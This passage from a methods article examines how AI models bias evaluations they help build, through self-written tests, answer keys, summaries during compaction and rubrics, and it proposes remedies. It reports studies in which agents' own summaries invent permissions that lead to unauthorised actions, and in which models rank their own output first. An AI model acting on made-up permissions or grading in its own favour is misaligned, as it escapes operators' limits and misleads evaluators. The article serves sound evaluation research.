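When the same model filled both roles, each of the three ranked itself first on average across the four languages. On Claude's test, where lower is better, Claude averaged 1.12, Gemini 1.46 and GPT-4.1 1.51. On GPT-4.1's test, GPT-4.1 came first at 1.22 and Claude last at 1.78. Anyone using one of these tests to choose a translation model would have chosen the model that wrote it. Gemini on Kurdish was the only exception to the bias in an individual language, with a score of 0.005.

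Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for why a model translates its own texts better. One is *translatability bias*, which can arise when a model writes a text and its reference translation together, because the model tends to avoid text that it can't translate well. When Gemini wrote only the Bemba texts, its MetricX-QE error score was 8.49. When it also wrote the reference translations, the score fell to 2.73, which means better translations. Claude's score fell much less, from 4.07 to 3.89.

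An evaluator can avoid this by asking the model for only the source text, but doing so didn't remove the bias. When each model wrote only the Bemba source texts and judged its own test, the biases were −0.515 for Gemini, −0.253 for GPT-4.1 and −0.763 for Claude.

The other explanation is that each model writes repetitive text in its own way. In Bemba and Aymara, each model's texts resembled its own texts on other topics more than they resembled the other models' texts, even though the prompts varied the topic, length and style. Some of Gemini's texts broke down completely. One, about mobile phones, repeated a single Aymara word dozens of times. Gemini's English translation of it left out the repetition and read as a normal paragraph.

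About 22% of Gemini's texts and 6% of GPT-4.1's contained at least ten repeated four-word sequences. When the models translated Gemini's repetitive Bemba texts, the repetition remained in 81% of Gemini's own translations, 87% of GPT-4.1's and 95% of Claude's, so Gemini handled its own texts only somewhat better than the others did. Claude's texts had no repetition of this kind, so repetition can't explain Claude's bias.

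The effect was much weaker with English source texts. In translation from English into Bemba or Aymara, no model's bias exceeded 0.15 in either direction. The models write varied English, so their texts have fewer distinctive patterns. For translation from Chinese into English, all scores were close to the maximum, which left little room for bias to appear.

Xu and colleagues also had the models write and judge prompts for a chatbot. They describe the bias on English prompts as near zero, which is accurate for Gemini (−0.018) and Claude (0.005). For GPT-4.1, it was −0.205, almost the same as its −0.218 on Bemba prompts. But the other two models also ranked better on GPT-4.1's English test than on the remaining tests, by 0.122 and 0.107, presumably because it produced more ties. GPT-4.1's bias towards itself relative to the others was therefore closer to 0.1. The tenancy team works in English,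 so it has less reason to worry about the wording of A's questions than about A's key.

Model-written tests also agreed more with each other when they ranked much weaker models. On Bemba, the three large models' tests all ranked the open-weight models Gemma 3, Mistral Large and Qwen3 in that order, although GPT-4.1's test placed Qwen3 lower than the other two tests did. None of the three open-weight models had written any of the tests. The agreement suggests that it matters less which of these large models writes the test when the tested models differ a lot in quality, but it doesn't prove that the order is right.

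The measure may exaggerate the problem, because it uses the other models' rankings as a stand-in for true quality, and those models favour themselves too. Suppose three equally good models each rank themselves first and the other two as tied, at 2.5. Each model's true rank is 2, so it overrates itself by 1 place, but the formula gives −1.5, an overrating of 1.5 places. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they measure a model's preference relative to its peers, not its distance from the truth. MetricX-QE makes the text-writing results more reliable because it comes from outside the three model families, but the other models still wrote the comparison texts.

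### Benchmarks with little or no self-bias

Several teams that built benchmarks with models have checked for this problem and found no general advantage for models from the generator's family. In *DevBench* (2026), three models from different families each wrote 684 candidate coding problems. In a regression that accounted for the tested model, the generator, the programming language and other factors, belonging to the generator's family had a small effect that was not statistically significant. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) reports a similar result with 560 questions from each of three generators. The models ranked almost identically on all three sets, with an agreement score of 0.987 out of 1.

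The average effect can be small even when the effects on individual models are large. In *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev et al., 2026), models from many families wrote tasks that require software tools, such as databases and web services. On average, models did 0.5 points better on tasks written by their own family. But GLM-5.1 solved 71.9% of its family's tasks and 46.4% of the rest, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did 18.5 points worse on its own family's tasks.

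These gaps partly reflect task difficulty, because Kamiński and colleagues didn't compare each model with others on the same tasks, and GLM models may have written easier tasks. The researchers also recalculated every model's score without the tasks from its own family. GLM-5.1 fell from second place to third, and the new ranking of all 24 models had a correlation of 0.997 with the old one. That high correlation across all the models wouldn't help a team testing only GLM-5.1.

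*PolicyLLM* (2026) also found effects in both directions, using questions about public policy. GPT-4o scored 7% higher on its own questions and Claude scored 15% lower on its own, so an evaluator can't assume that a model will always score higher on questions it wrote.

Evaluators can also mistake ability for self-bias. In *MultivationBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about people's motives, models from the generators' families scored 5.9 points higher than other models. If authorship had given them an advantage, their lead should have been larger on the tasks that models wrote than on the benchmark's other kind of task, but it was not. These models were probably just better, since benchmark designers usually pick strong models as generators.

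### Independent answer keys

The most direct remedy for wrong labels is to keep the target model from writing the answer key. *SemVerBench* (Chen and Liu, 2026) did this for questions about software versions, such as whether version 1.0.5 satisfies a rule that asks for anything above 1. (Under the rules of two of the three packaging systems tested, it doesn't, because ">1" means version 2 or later.) Claude, GPT and Gemini models proposed 180 of the 240 questions, and the official test suites supplied the rest. Chen and Liu discarded the models' suggested answers, computed each answer with two independently written programs, and kept a question only if both programs gave the same result.

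No model did significantly better on its own questions, and Gemini did significantly worse. GPT-4.1 had the largest advantage, at ten points, but each family proposed only 60 questions, so the study could have missed a real effect of that size.

In most subjects, no program can compute the answers, but people can often supply them. For *SOMA* (2026), a benchmark on human movement in video, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote questions by filling in fixed templates, and fixed rules selected the correct and incorrect options from human annotations. This gives the model little influence over the answer key or the wording, but it limits the test to questions that fit the templates.

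People can also check a key that a model has drafted, though this may take more work than expected. *Diagnosing Long-Video Quantitative Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs via Enumeration and Counting* (2026) reports that people had to correct 60.9% of the question-and-answer pairs that Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted for EC-Bench, a test of counting in long videos. The errors included wrong answers, missing items, duplicates and inexact timings. A quick look at a sample of A's 100 answers would probably not be enough.

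Even a perfect key doesn't correct bias in the choice of questions. In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025), six models set each other questions about the output of short programs. Running the program gave the correct answer, so no model could put its own mistakes in the key. When the analysis was limited to questions that the model that wrote them answered correctly in more than 55% of attempts, four of the models did best on their own questions, and a fifth came close. The sixth had written no questions that met this threshold.

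Some of that advantage is automatic, because if a team keeps only the questions that A can answer, A will do well on them whatever its general ability. The filter still seems sensible, since a question that its own writer can't answer may be faulty. Kamiński and colleagues built every task from a run in which a model had succeeded, which may have contributed to GLM-5.1's high score on its own family's tasks.

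Filters can also put a tested model at a disadvantage. To remove questions that don't need the video, *SOMA* dropped those that Gemini 2.5 Flash and at least one of three other models could answer without watching it. This removed some of the questions Gemini was best at guessing, but may have kept questions that models not used in the filter could guess. A team can avoid both problems by having people, or models that it isn't testing, decide which questions to drop.

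If people and programs can't check the whole key, other models can, but they miss many errors. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested 14 models as checkers and found that 26% of the invalid labels were missed by all 14, while only 2% were caught by all 14. Stronger checkers may not solve this, since Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models have more errors in common, even when they come from different developers.

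Models can still help people find questions whose answer keys may be wrong. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) compared three models' answers with the official key of a 1,500-question test about images. On 134 questions, every model with a readable answer chose the same option, which differed from the key. Either the key or the models could be wrong on those questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% by chance. Degtiarev and colleagues therefore treat the 134 questions as candidates for human review and don't change the key based on the models' answers alone.

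### Combining several generators

Silencer, the method that Yuan and colleagues developed to reduce self-bias, uses several generators instead of an independent answer key. To widen the choice of questions, each generator first lists attributes that a question could have, such as its topic or the number of reasoning steps, with possible values for each. Every generator then receives all the lists, merges the best entries into one list and writes its questions from it.

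Next, a randomly chosen model from the group rephrases each question. The group then answers the rephrased questions, and the original generator reads all the answers and their reasoning before assigning a final label. Yuan and colleagues call these steps attribute integration, cross-paraphrase and label calibration.

The last step combines the generators' tests into one. At first, every test has equal weight. The method calculates each model's average score across the tests and checks how closely each test's scores correlate with those averages. Tests with a higher correlation get more weight, and the calculation repeats until the weights stop changing. The final test takes more questions from the generators whose tests have more weight.

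The table shows the results for one way of writing the questions. The correlation columns show how closely the models' scores matched their scores on the human-made test.

| Version of the test | Self-bias, mathematics | Correlation | Self-bias, language | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single generator | 0.121 | 0.786 | 0.080 | 0.682 |
| With merged attributes, rewriting and label calibration | 0.100 | 0.837 | 0.052 | 0.715 |
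| The same, with generators combined equally | 0.022 | 0.922 | 0.008 | 0.795 |
| The same, with weights | 0.014 | 0.939 | 0.001 | 0.834 |

Across three subjects and two ways of writing questions, the average correlation with the human-made tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The full method used about 30% more tokens, the units of text that models process and developers usually charge for.

Most of the reduction in self-bias came from combining the tests. In mathematics, the three steps that change individual questions and labels reduced self-bias by 0.02, and combining the generators' tests with equal weight then reduced it by nearly 0.08. This is largely dilution, since a model that wrote a seventh of the questions can gain from only that seventh. The self-bias of an equally weighted test was 0.031 with three generators and 0.008 with seven. Writing more questions with the same number of generators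 made no difference.

Wrong labels were the largest cause of self-bias in mathematics, but label calibration alone only reduced the bias from 0.121 to 0.111, while rewriting alone reduced it to 0.107. This is probably because most of the wrong labels survived calibration. The generator that made the original mistake also makes the final decision on whether to correct it. As judged by o3-mini, the share of correct labels rose from 87.7% to 89.2% on average, and it fell slightly for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

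The other steps also have gaps. Merging the attributes can't add a topic that none of the models listed. Rewriting replaces one model's style with another's, and since the method picks the rewriter at random from the whole group, a question sometimes goes back to the model that wrote it. The method gives more weight to tests that agree with the group, so if most of the generators make the same error, a test with the right answer will get less weight.

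Dilution also works best when every tested model has contributed a similar share of the questions. Suppose seven models write a test that they and an eighth model then take. Each of the seven may have a small advantage on its own questions, and the eighth has none. Because the tenancy team wants to test A, it would be simpler to leave A and its relatives out of the group of generators.

### Filtering out repetitive text

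For tests without an answer key, Xu and colleagues propose a filter that removes a model's most repetitive texts. The evaluator has the model write about four times as many texts as the test needs. A program measures each text's similarity to the others by counting shared character sequences, then averages the similarity to its five closest matches. The evaluator keeps the texts with the lowest averages.

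Xu and colleagues tested this by choosing 50 of 200 texts in three ways. The table shows the bias, averaged over Bemba and Aymara, when the models only wrote the texts.

| Texts kept | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most repetitive | −0.240 | −0.296 | −0.205 |
| Random | −0.207 | −0.240 | −0.053 |
| Most varied | −0.170 | −0.195 | 0.045 |

The difference between the most repetitive and the most varied texts was significant for all three models. But without the filter, an evaluator would pick texts at random, not the most repetitive ones. Compared with random selection, the filter removed less than a fifth of the bias for Gemini and GPT-4.1.

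When the models also judged, Gemini's bias shrank from −0.400 with the most repetitive texts to −0.250 with the most varied, a larger reduction than when it only wrote the texts. Claude's shrank only from −0.685 to −0.600, and GPT-4.1's didn't change significantly. The filter works on the texts, so it can't correct a judge's preference for its own translations. It also can't measure whether a varied set of texts covers the right subjects.

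A different model could rewrite the texts to remove the original writer's patterns, but Xu and colleagues warn that the rewriter may add its own biases. If the tenancy team had B rewrite A's questions before comparing A with B, the wording might favour B, and A would still have selected the questions. A person or an unrelated model would be a better rewriter, but the team would also have to ask for new questions to cover what A left out.

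## Preparing summaries and other context

Suppose the tenancy team has replaced A's questions with independent ones. A still reads its own two-page summary in the long-file condition.

Models often read their own summaries in ordinary use too, because a long task eventually fills the context. According to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), the software running the task usually prompts the model to summarise its progress when the context is 90–95% full, then starts a fresh context with that summary. Programmers call this *compaction*. *Beyond Token Savings* (Satish, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) cites records from the coding assistant GitHub Copilot in which sessions that needed compaction accounted for 44.2% of all tokens served. So a test built on a long task may contain several summaries by the target model even if nobody on the team asked for one.

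### What a summary changes

A's choice of what to include in its summary can affect more than its caution. If A leaves out a repair invoice, it can't mention the invoice when it advises the tenant, and the team may conclude that A overlooks evidence.

A also chooses how to describe what it keeps. Suppose the landlord wrote that he would "look at the boiler after the holidays". A could summarise this as "the landlord has agreed to inspect the boiler" or as "the landlord has not committed to a repair". Both are defensible, but the second is more likely to prompt a warning. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a paper on compaction in coding agents, points out that a summary restates earlier work in another voice, which can change what seems settled or important and "how cautious the agent should be".

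Some summaries also contain errors. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, gave small open-weight models simulated office and coding tasks, with a ledger that recorded which actions they could take without approval. Partway through each task, the software deleted the history and the model continued from its own summary. Two AI readers checked the summaries that a simple program had flagged as suspicious. On one set of new tasks, 1.2% of Qwen3-8B's summaries and 2.4% of gpt-oss-20b's contained a restriction that the ledger didn't support, while 0.1% and 1.3% contained an unsupported permission. The true rates are probably higher, since the readers saw only flagged summaries. In one case, a manager had approved a change and then withdrawn the approval, but the summary recorded a conditional approval.

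To test whether such sentences affected the model's later behavior, Chu restarted each task from the moment of compaction, four times with the original summary and four times with neutral filler in place of the unsupported sentence. On the tasks used to develop the experiment, the model asked for confirmation in 98% of runs with the original sentence and 59% with the filler. Replacing the sentence made almost no difference in the main test, which Chu had planned in advance and ran on new tasks. The model asked in 126 of 148 runs with the original sentence and in 119 with the filler (p = 0.58). In a follow-up, Chu found an effect but describes it as fragile (p = 0.027).

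False permissions may matter more. Replacing them reduced unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, although Chu decided to pool those runs only after seeing the results. In a later set, the drop was smaller, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs.

An invented warning in A's summary might make little difference, because A might have given the same warning anyway. The team can check this by replacing the warning in the summary and running the questions again.

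A's summary is also worded the way A tends to write, and A might follow familiar wording more readily. There is little direct evidence for this. One measure of familiarity is perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to the model. *Beyond Perplexity* (2025) found only a weak association between a summary's perplexity for the model reading it and how well that model then answered questions. That result concerns accuracy, so it doesn't rule out an effect on caution.

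### Short summaries compared with full conversations

Huang and colleagues ran the most relevant large experiment on models' own summaries, using 350 real conversations between people and chatbots. Most were 5 to 10 rounds long, on subjects such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. Four models wrote new replies to the users' messages: Qwen3-4B, a DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.2. From the second round on, each model answered once with the full conversation so far and once with each of four reduced versions. GPT-5 compared each reply based on a reduced version with the reply based on the full conversation, in random order, for quality and for staying on topic.

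The table shows how many of the four models did about as well with each reduced history as with the full one.

| What the model saw of the earlier conversation | On topic | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Only the previous message and reply | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| User's messages, without the replies | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

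The standard for "about as well" was fairly lenient. A reduced history passed if its win rate was statistically tied with or higher than the full history's, or if the two confidence intervals were no more than ten percentage points apart. Still, the summaries often did better than the full history, and they made the models' replies about 25% shorter.

When given the full history, models tended to repeat earlier material. One user asked why a training method divides by a certain quantity, then asked what this would mean for a network far from the right solution. With the full history, the model gave eight points, six of which answered the earlier question. With summaries instead, it gave four points about the new question. Huang and colleagues classified 36.4% of the later user messages as new requests that the model could answer without the history.

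The experiment doesn't show that self-written summaries are harmless, because the summarised history was shorter than the full one and also had a different author. The tested model wrote the summaries, while other chatbots had written the full replies, which came from the conversation logs. To separate the effect of length from that of authorship, the researchers would have needed one-sentence summaries by another model. They did run a version in which each model's own full replies went back into its context, but that version had no summaries.

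The outcome being measured also matters. The tenancy team is measuring caution, and a summary could make A's advice more cautious without changing its quality.

GPT-5 judged replies from GPT-5.2, a model from its own family. This matters less here than in a ranking, because both replies in each pair came from the same model, so a general preference for GPT-5.2's writing largely cancels. It wouldn't cancel completely if one kind of history led GPT-5.2 to write in a style that GPT-5 prefers, such as shorter replies. One author checked 80 of GPT-5's verdicts across the four models and agreed with 74 of them on quality.

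### Errors that stay in the conversation

Huang and colleagues also measured context pollution by having Claude Haiku 4.5 examine 729 replies by GPT-5.2. It found pollution in 104 replies (14.3%), across 59 of 150 conversations. The most common type was following an earlier reply instead of the user's latest instruction. Other types were reusing unsuitable code and repeating a false fact. In one conversation, a user asked for code using one method, UMAP, and later for code using another, t-SNE. GPT-5.2 carried a setting from the UMAP code into the new code, where it caused a bug. Without the earlier reply in its context, GPT-5.2 wrote correct code.

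To test whether the length of the history caused the pollution, the researchers reran the conversations behind the 96 flagged replies of the three most common types. They replaced all the earlier chatbot replies with Wikipedia passages or unrelated code of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. Haiku found no pollution in any of the new replies.

This makes length an unlikely cause, but zero out of 96 is weaker evidence than it looks. The filler contained no earlier mistake for GPT-5.2 to repeat. Some of the flagged replies would probably also have passed on a second attempt with the original history, and running that control would show how many.

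In one of these tests, GPT-5.2 apologised for its "earlier replies", which were actually Wikipedia filler. The model apparently treats text as its own because of where it appears in the conversation, regardless of who wrote it. It might react the same way to an outside summary pasted in as one of its earlier replies.

Wrong answers left in a conversation can make a model much less accurate. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, tested Qwen3-8B on mathematical word problems. It got 90.2% right when the whole problem came in one message, and 87.4% when the problem was split into pieces within one message. When the user sent the same pieces in the same order but one at a time, and the model replied after each, it got 65.9%. Most of the loss therefore came from the exchange of messages, during which the model had already committed itself to guesses.

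They then gave the model complete problems and added a wrong number. Accuracy fell from 90.2% to 33.0% when the number appeared in a solution attributed to the assistant, and to 63.1% when it appeared as a hint from the user. The solution and the hint had different formats, and Lin and colleagues say that this wasn't a matched test of trust, so the gap doesn't establish that models trust their own text more than a user's.

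An outside summariser can inherit these errors. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) describes a method in which a separate step works out what the user wants before the assistant answers. This step normally reads only the user's messages. When it could also see the assistant's earlier replies, the assistant's accuracy fell from 80% to 40% in mathematics, from 53% to 11% in coding and from 32% to 8% on database queries. Each figure comes from a single run on about 20 difficult problems, but the drops are large. Telling the model to ignore the assistant's reasoning didn't close the gap, so the researchers had to remove the replies.

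The same researchers tested a summariser told to preserve the conversation's content faithfully. This didn't help on 107 database conversations, where the assistant got 53.3% right with these summaries and 56.1% with the full history. A faithful summary keeps any wrong answers the assistant gave, and a version of the summariser that wasn't told to look for errors pointed out none of the assistant's mistakes in 340 summaries.

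Most of the assistant's text does no harm. When the researchers removed 111 passages from 30 conversations, one at a time, accuracy hardly changed on average. But 16 of the removals changed it by at least 25 percentage points in either direction, compared with about 9 expected by chance. If pollution is this concentrated, an evaluator who reads a few pages of transcript could easily miss it.

Deleting all of the target model's earlier replies isn't a safe general solution either. In a simulated telecom help desk, it reduced the success rate to 0% for every model tested, because the diagnostic results appeared only in the assistant's messages.

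### Do models rely more on context they wrote?

None of these experiments shows whether A would follow its own summary more closely than an equally good one by another writer. The clearest attempts to test this are from 2024 and used models that are now old.

Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, gave models factual questions with two short passages, one from Wikipedia and one by a language model. They kept only questions on which the two passages led to different answers and only one answer was right. This let them trace each answer to a passage. Let *g* be the share of answers that matched the model-written passage and *r* the share that matched the Wikipedia passage. Their measure of reliance is:

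reliance on model-written text = (*g* − *r*) / (*g* + *r*)

The score runs from −1, if every traced answer comes from Wikipedia, to 1, if every one comes from the model-written passage. A score of 0.60 means that 80% of the traced answers came from the model-written passage. The table shows scores on questions from two sets, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The Wikipedia passage was right for all of these questions, so the ideal score is −1.

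| Reader | Writer of the passage | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 13B | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 13B | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Llama 2 13B | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Both models relied heavily on wrong passages, whichever model wrote them. Llama 2 relied more on its own passages in both question sets, but GPT-3.5 did so only on Natural Questions. A smaller Llama 2 model relied most on passages by Llama 2 13B. The comparison isn't fully fair, because each pair of reader and writer was tested on its own selection of questions.

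Tan and colleagues linked this reliance to the model-written passages' similarity to the question and their completeness. On one set, these passages shared about twice as much vocabulary with the question as the Wikipedia passages did. They were also more complete, because the Wikipedia passages were slices of longer articles. When the researchers had models write longer passages and cut them to the same length at the end of a sentence, GPT-3.5's score on Natural Questions fell from 0.75 to 0.49. Agreement with what the models already remembered wasn't the main cause, since the scores changed little on questions where the model's answer from memory differed from both passages.

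Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, found almost no preference for self-written text. They had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B paraphrase human-written passages, then gave each model two versions of a passage and checked which one it used to answer a question. When both versions were true or both were false, GPT-3.5 chose its own version 49–59% of the time and Llama 2 41–52%, where 50% means no preference. Order mattered more for GPT-3.5, which chose the first passage more than 70% of the time.

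The two studies differ most when the model's own passage is wrong and the other passage is right. In such cases on Natural Questions, Tan and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 gave the right answer 15% of the time, while Chen and colleagues found that it preferred the correct passage 70% of the time.

The most likely explanation is that the models had more choice over content in one study than in the other. Chen and colleagues had models paraphrase existing passages, so both versions contained nearly the same material and were about equally relevant to the question. Tan and colleagues had models write background for a particular question, so a model could choose every fact to fit that question. A further test by Chen and colleagues, in which a model wrote passages directly from a question and its answer, supports this explanation. GPT-3.5 chose those passages 86% of the time on one set of questions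 and 75% on the other. But Llama 2 chose them only 38% and 57% of the time, and the test used just 100 passages.

The two studies also produced their false passages differently. Tan and colleagues used the models' natural mistakes, which the same model may judge correct. Chen and colleagues inserted a false answer into the passage, and sometimes the model could answer correctly. On Natural Questions, when both passages were false, GPT-3.5 chose its own passage 63–64% of the time. Perhaps authorship matters more when the facts don't favor either passage.

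If this explanation is right, A should show little preference for a summary that closely follows the file. It may rely much more on one it wrote while it could see the tenant's questions.

No newer experiment appears to have tested several summary writers with each of several readers. In the closest one, from *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered using contexts prepared by five different models. It got 21.3% right with the full history, and each prepared context raised this by the following amount.

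| Model that prepared the context | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 39.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash itself | 28.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 27.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.9 |

The strongest models generally prepared the most useful contexts, and DeepSeek did better with contexts prepared by Kimi than with its own. Satish and colleagues also varied the summariser but kept the same coding agent. On 25 tasks, the agent succeeded 53.3% of the time with its own summaries and 37.3% and 28.0% of the time with summaries by two smaller models. Smaller models may write worse summaries, so this doesn't show that the agent did better because it wrote the summaries itself.

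Neither experiment can measure such an advantage, because each had only one reader. With two models, A and B, each reading both summaries, an evaluator could calculate it. Let *AB* be A's score after reading B's summary, and so on, with the reader first:

own-summary effect = [(*AA* − *AB*) + (*BB* − *BA*)] / 2

Suppose model A scores 7.5 for caution with its own summary and 6.5 with B's, while model B scores 6.8 with A's summary and 6.4 with its own. The own-summary effect is (1.0 − 0.4) / 2, or 0.3 points. Averaged across both models, A's summary raises caution by 0.7 points compared with B's. Here, which summary a model reads affects its caution more than whether it wrote that summary.

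### Repeated rounds

In the earlier example of monthly tests, A's caution score kept rising as A updated its summary from its own replies. We can use simple arithmetic to work out when such a rise would stop.

Let *x* be the lean of A's replies in one round, meaning how much more cautious they are than the case file justifies. Suppose the replies from each round become the context for the next. A adds a lean of its own, *x*₀, and picks up a fraction *k* of the lean in its context. Then:

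*x*(next) = *x*₀ + *k* · *x*(now)

The table starts from a context with no lean and sets *x*₀ at 0.10.

| Round | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.150 | 0.180 |
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.244 |
| 4 | 0.188 | 0.295 |
| 10 | 0.200 | 0.446 |
| Final level | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The lean stops changing when *x*(next) equals *x*(now). Solving *x* = *x*₀ + *k* · *x* gives a final level of *x*₀ / (1 − *k*), as long as *k* is below 1. If *k* is 1, the lean grows by 0.10 every round. If *k* is above 1, the growth speeds up.

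A model that adds the same small lean each time can therefore end up with two or five times that lean, depending on *k*. A short test can also understate the final lean. With *k* at 0.8, the lean is less than halfway to its final level after three rounds.

Now suppose a separate writer prepares one summary with a lean of *w*, and A reads that same summary every month. The lean of A's replies is:

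*x* = *x*₀ + *k* · *w*

The lean stays the same in every round because A's replies never return to its context. If *w* is 0.10 and *k* is 0.8, the lean is 0.18 in both the first month and the tenth.

The outside writer's lean still adds *k* · *w* to each model's result. When the team compares A with B, these additions cancel only if both models respond to the summary equally. If *w* is 0.1 and *k* is 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B, the summary adds 0.08 to A's lean and 0.05 to B's. A will then seem 0.03 more cautious than B even if both are equally cautious without the summary.

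A wrong solution in the context can lower one model's score much more than another's. Lin and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer a problem given gradually over a conversation as it would if given the complete prompt at once. The original and the trained copy both scored 90.2% on the clean problems. With the wrong solution in the context, the original's score fell to 33.0% and the trained copy's to 89.3%.

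Real summaries won't follow the formula exactly. *k* may vary with the subject, and a model may drop a warning in one round and exaggerate it in the next, which fits the mixed results Geng and colleagues found for repeated rewriting. But the loop is realistic. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) explains that an agent writes each new summary from the previous one and whatever has happened since. By then the old summary is the agent's only record of the earlier work, so the agent can't go back to correct a mistake.

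The team can estimate *k* by giving A two versions of a summary that differ only in a few added warnings. It then divides the change in the lean of A's replies by the change in the lean of the summary, measuring both on the same scale, such as the share of sentences that contain a warning.

### Choosing what the target model reads

**The team should use the source text if it fits in the prompt.** Many models can read a 300-page file in a single prompt. This may be too expensive to do every month, but the team can do it once and use the result to check its summaries. The team should also start a new conversation for each of the twenty questions.

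If the file is too long, the team can first try removing material by a fixed rule, such as dropping duplicate letters and routine payment records. Satish and colleagues compared such trimming with model-written summaries in coding tasks. For one Qwen model, clearing old tool outputs cut token use to 57% of the original and left the success rate mostly unchanged. Summaries saved about as many tokens but lowered the success rate by 11 percentage points. Old tool outputs are probably easier to do without than letters about a tenancy, so the team should check that its rule doesn't remove anything important.

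**Otherwise, all models should get exactly the same saved summary.** Someone other than A writes it before A or B answers any questions. The writer should see the file, but not the test questions or A's replies. A separate model is a practical choice of writer. *SUMONE* (2026), for example, describes a summariser trained on about 5,000 examples that works with other models without changes to them.

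The sentence that introduces the summary should also be the same for every model. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the text that OpenAI's coding tool Codex places before a summary, which attributes the summary to "another language model", though the same model has often written it. If the team kept that sentence for A but told B that a lawyer had written the summary, the two models might give it different weight. The team should also present the summary as a document from the user, not as one of the model's earlier replies.

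The team gets at least two independent summaries, for example one from a housing lawyer and one from a model unrelated to A or B. It then runs the whole test with each summary and reports both results. A large difference means that the score depends on who wrote the summary. Agreement is less informative if both writers are models, since they may make the same mistakes.

**Two people should check each summary against the file.** One finds the page that supports each sentence. The other picks documents from the file at random and checks whether the summary leaves out anything that would change the advice, because checking sentences one by one won't reveal omissions. They should correct any error they find instead of deleting it. In Chu's main test, replacing the unsupported restriction with neutral filler had little effect, but in a follow-up, replacing it with the true permission stopped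 most of the requests for confirmation.

**The test should include a condition without the summary.** The team should give A the existing one-paragraph description of the dispute in both conditions and add the summary in only one, so that the summary is the only difference. A's replies may mention details that appear only in the summary, and a grader could then tell which condition they came from.

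With these invented results, the team could see how much of its original two-point gap came from A's own summary:

| What A reads in addition to the short description | Average caution |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.5 |
| Full file | 6.2 |
| Lawyer's summary | 6.4 |
| Unrelated model's summary | 6.0 |
| A's summary | 7.5 |

The file itself raises A's caution by 0.7 points, and the two independent summaries raise it by about the same amount. A's own summary raises it by 2.0 points. The team can use either independent summary for its monthly tests, although a difference of 0.2 points between two models would be too small to interpret.

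Sometimes the target model should write its own summaries. If a company wants to know how well a coding agent completes week-long projects, the evaluators should let the agent summarise its own work, because those summaries are part of what the company is buying and a stronger model's summaries could make the agent look better than it is. The evaluators should also save every summary, so that they can later replace one and see whether a failure came from the summary or from the work that followed.

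## Preparing rubrics, reference answers and relevance labels

Even with independent questions and an independent summary, the tenancy team is still grading replies with A's rubric. A rubric reflects its writer's standards for a good answer, and A's standards also shape its replies. Suppose the rubric for one question lists ten points and A's reply covers nine of them. B's reply covers six, plus three that a housing lawyer would consider essential but that A left out of the rubric. A gets nine marks and B gets six, partly because A wrote both the rubric and the higher-scoring reply.

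The same thing can happen with a *reference answer*, a sample answer that the grader compares with each reply, and with *relevance labels*, which record which documents count as useful results for a search. Most of the research on this problem comes from search engine evaluation, where researchers can compare a model's labels with people's.

### The ceiling on measured performance

Soboroff (2024) argues in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* that if a model writes the relevance labels, the scores cannot show that a search system is better than that model. Soboroff works at the US standards institute NIST, which runs the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where research groups test their search systems on shared tasks. Labelling the documents for a typical task takes six contractors two to four weeks, which makes it very tempting to use a model instead.

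His argument starts from the idea that searching and labelling are the same task. A search system predicts which documents are relevant, and so does the person or model that labels them. Evaluators treat the labels as the truth, but they could just as well treat the system's results as the truth and grade the labeller.

A system gets a perfect score if it ranks every document labelled relevant above all the others. As in the BM25 example, a new model that finds relevant documents the labeller missed will therefore score lower than the labeller would.

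Soboroff acknowledges that human labels also limit the performance a test can measure. But search systems are supposed to understand documents as well as people do, so a limit at the human level at least represents the goal, whereas using a model's labels makes matching that model the goal.

The ceiling matters less when all the systems are well below it, because even imperfect labels can separate a poor system from a decent one. Soboroff also makes an exception for a labeller that has more information than the systems it grades, such as a model trained on people's labels for the same searches. In the tenancy test, a model given the full file and a lawyer's notes could reasonably draft criteria for an adviser given only a summary, but the drafting model shouldn't be A, because it would still have its own tendencies.

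### Reranking search results with the evaluator

Dietz and colleagues tested what happens when a search system uses the same model-based labels as its evaluators. They used UMBRELA, an open-source tool that has a language model grade how relevant a document is to a query. They took the top 60 systems from a TREC 2024 track on retrieval for AI-written answers and re-sorted each system's results by UMBRELA's grades. They then scored the new rankings with UMBRELA's labels and with human labels.

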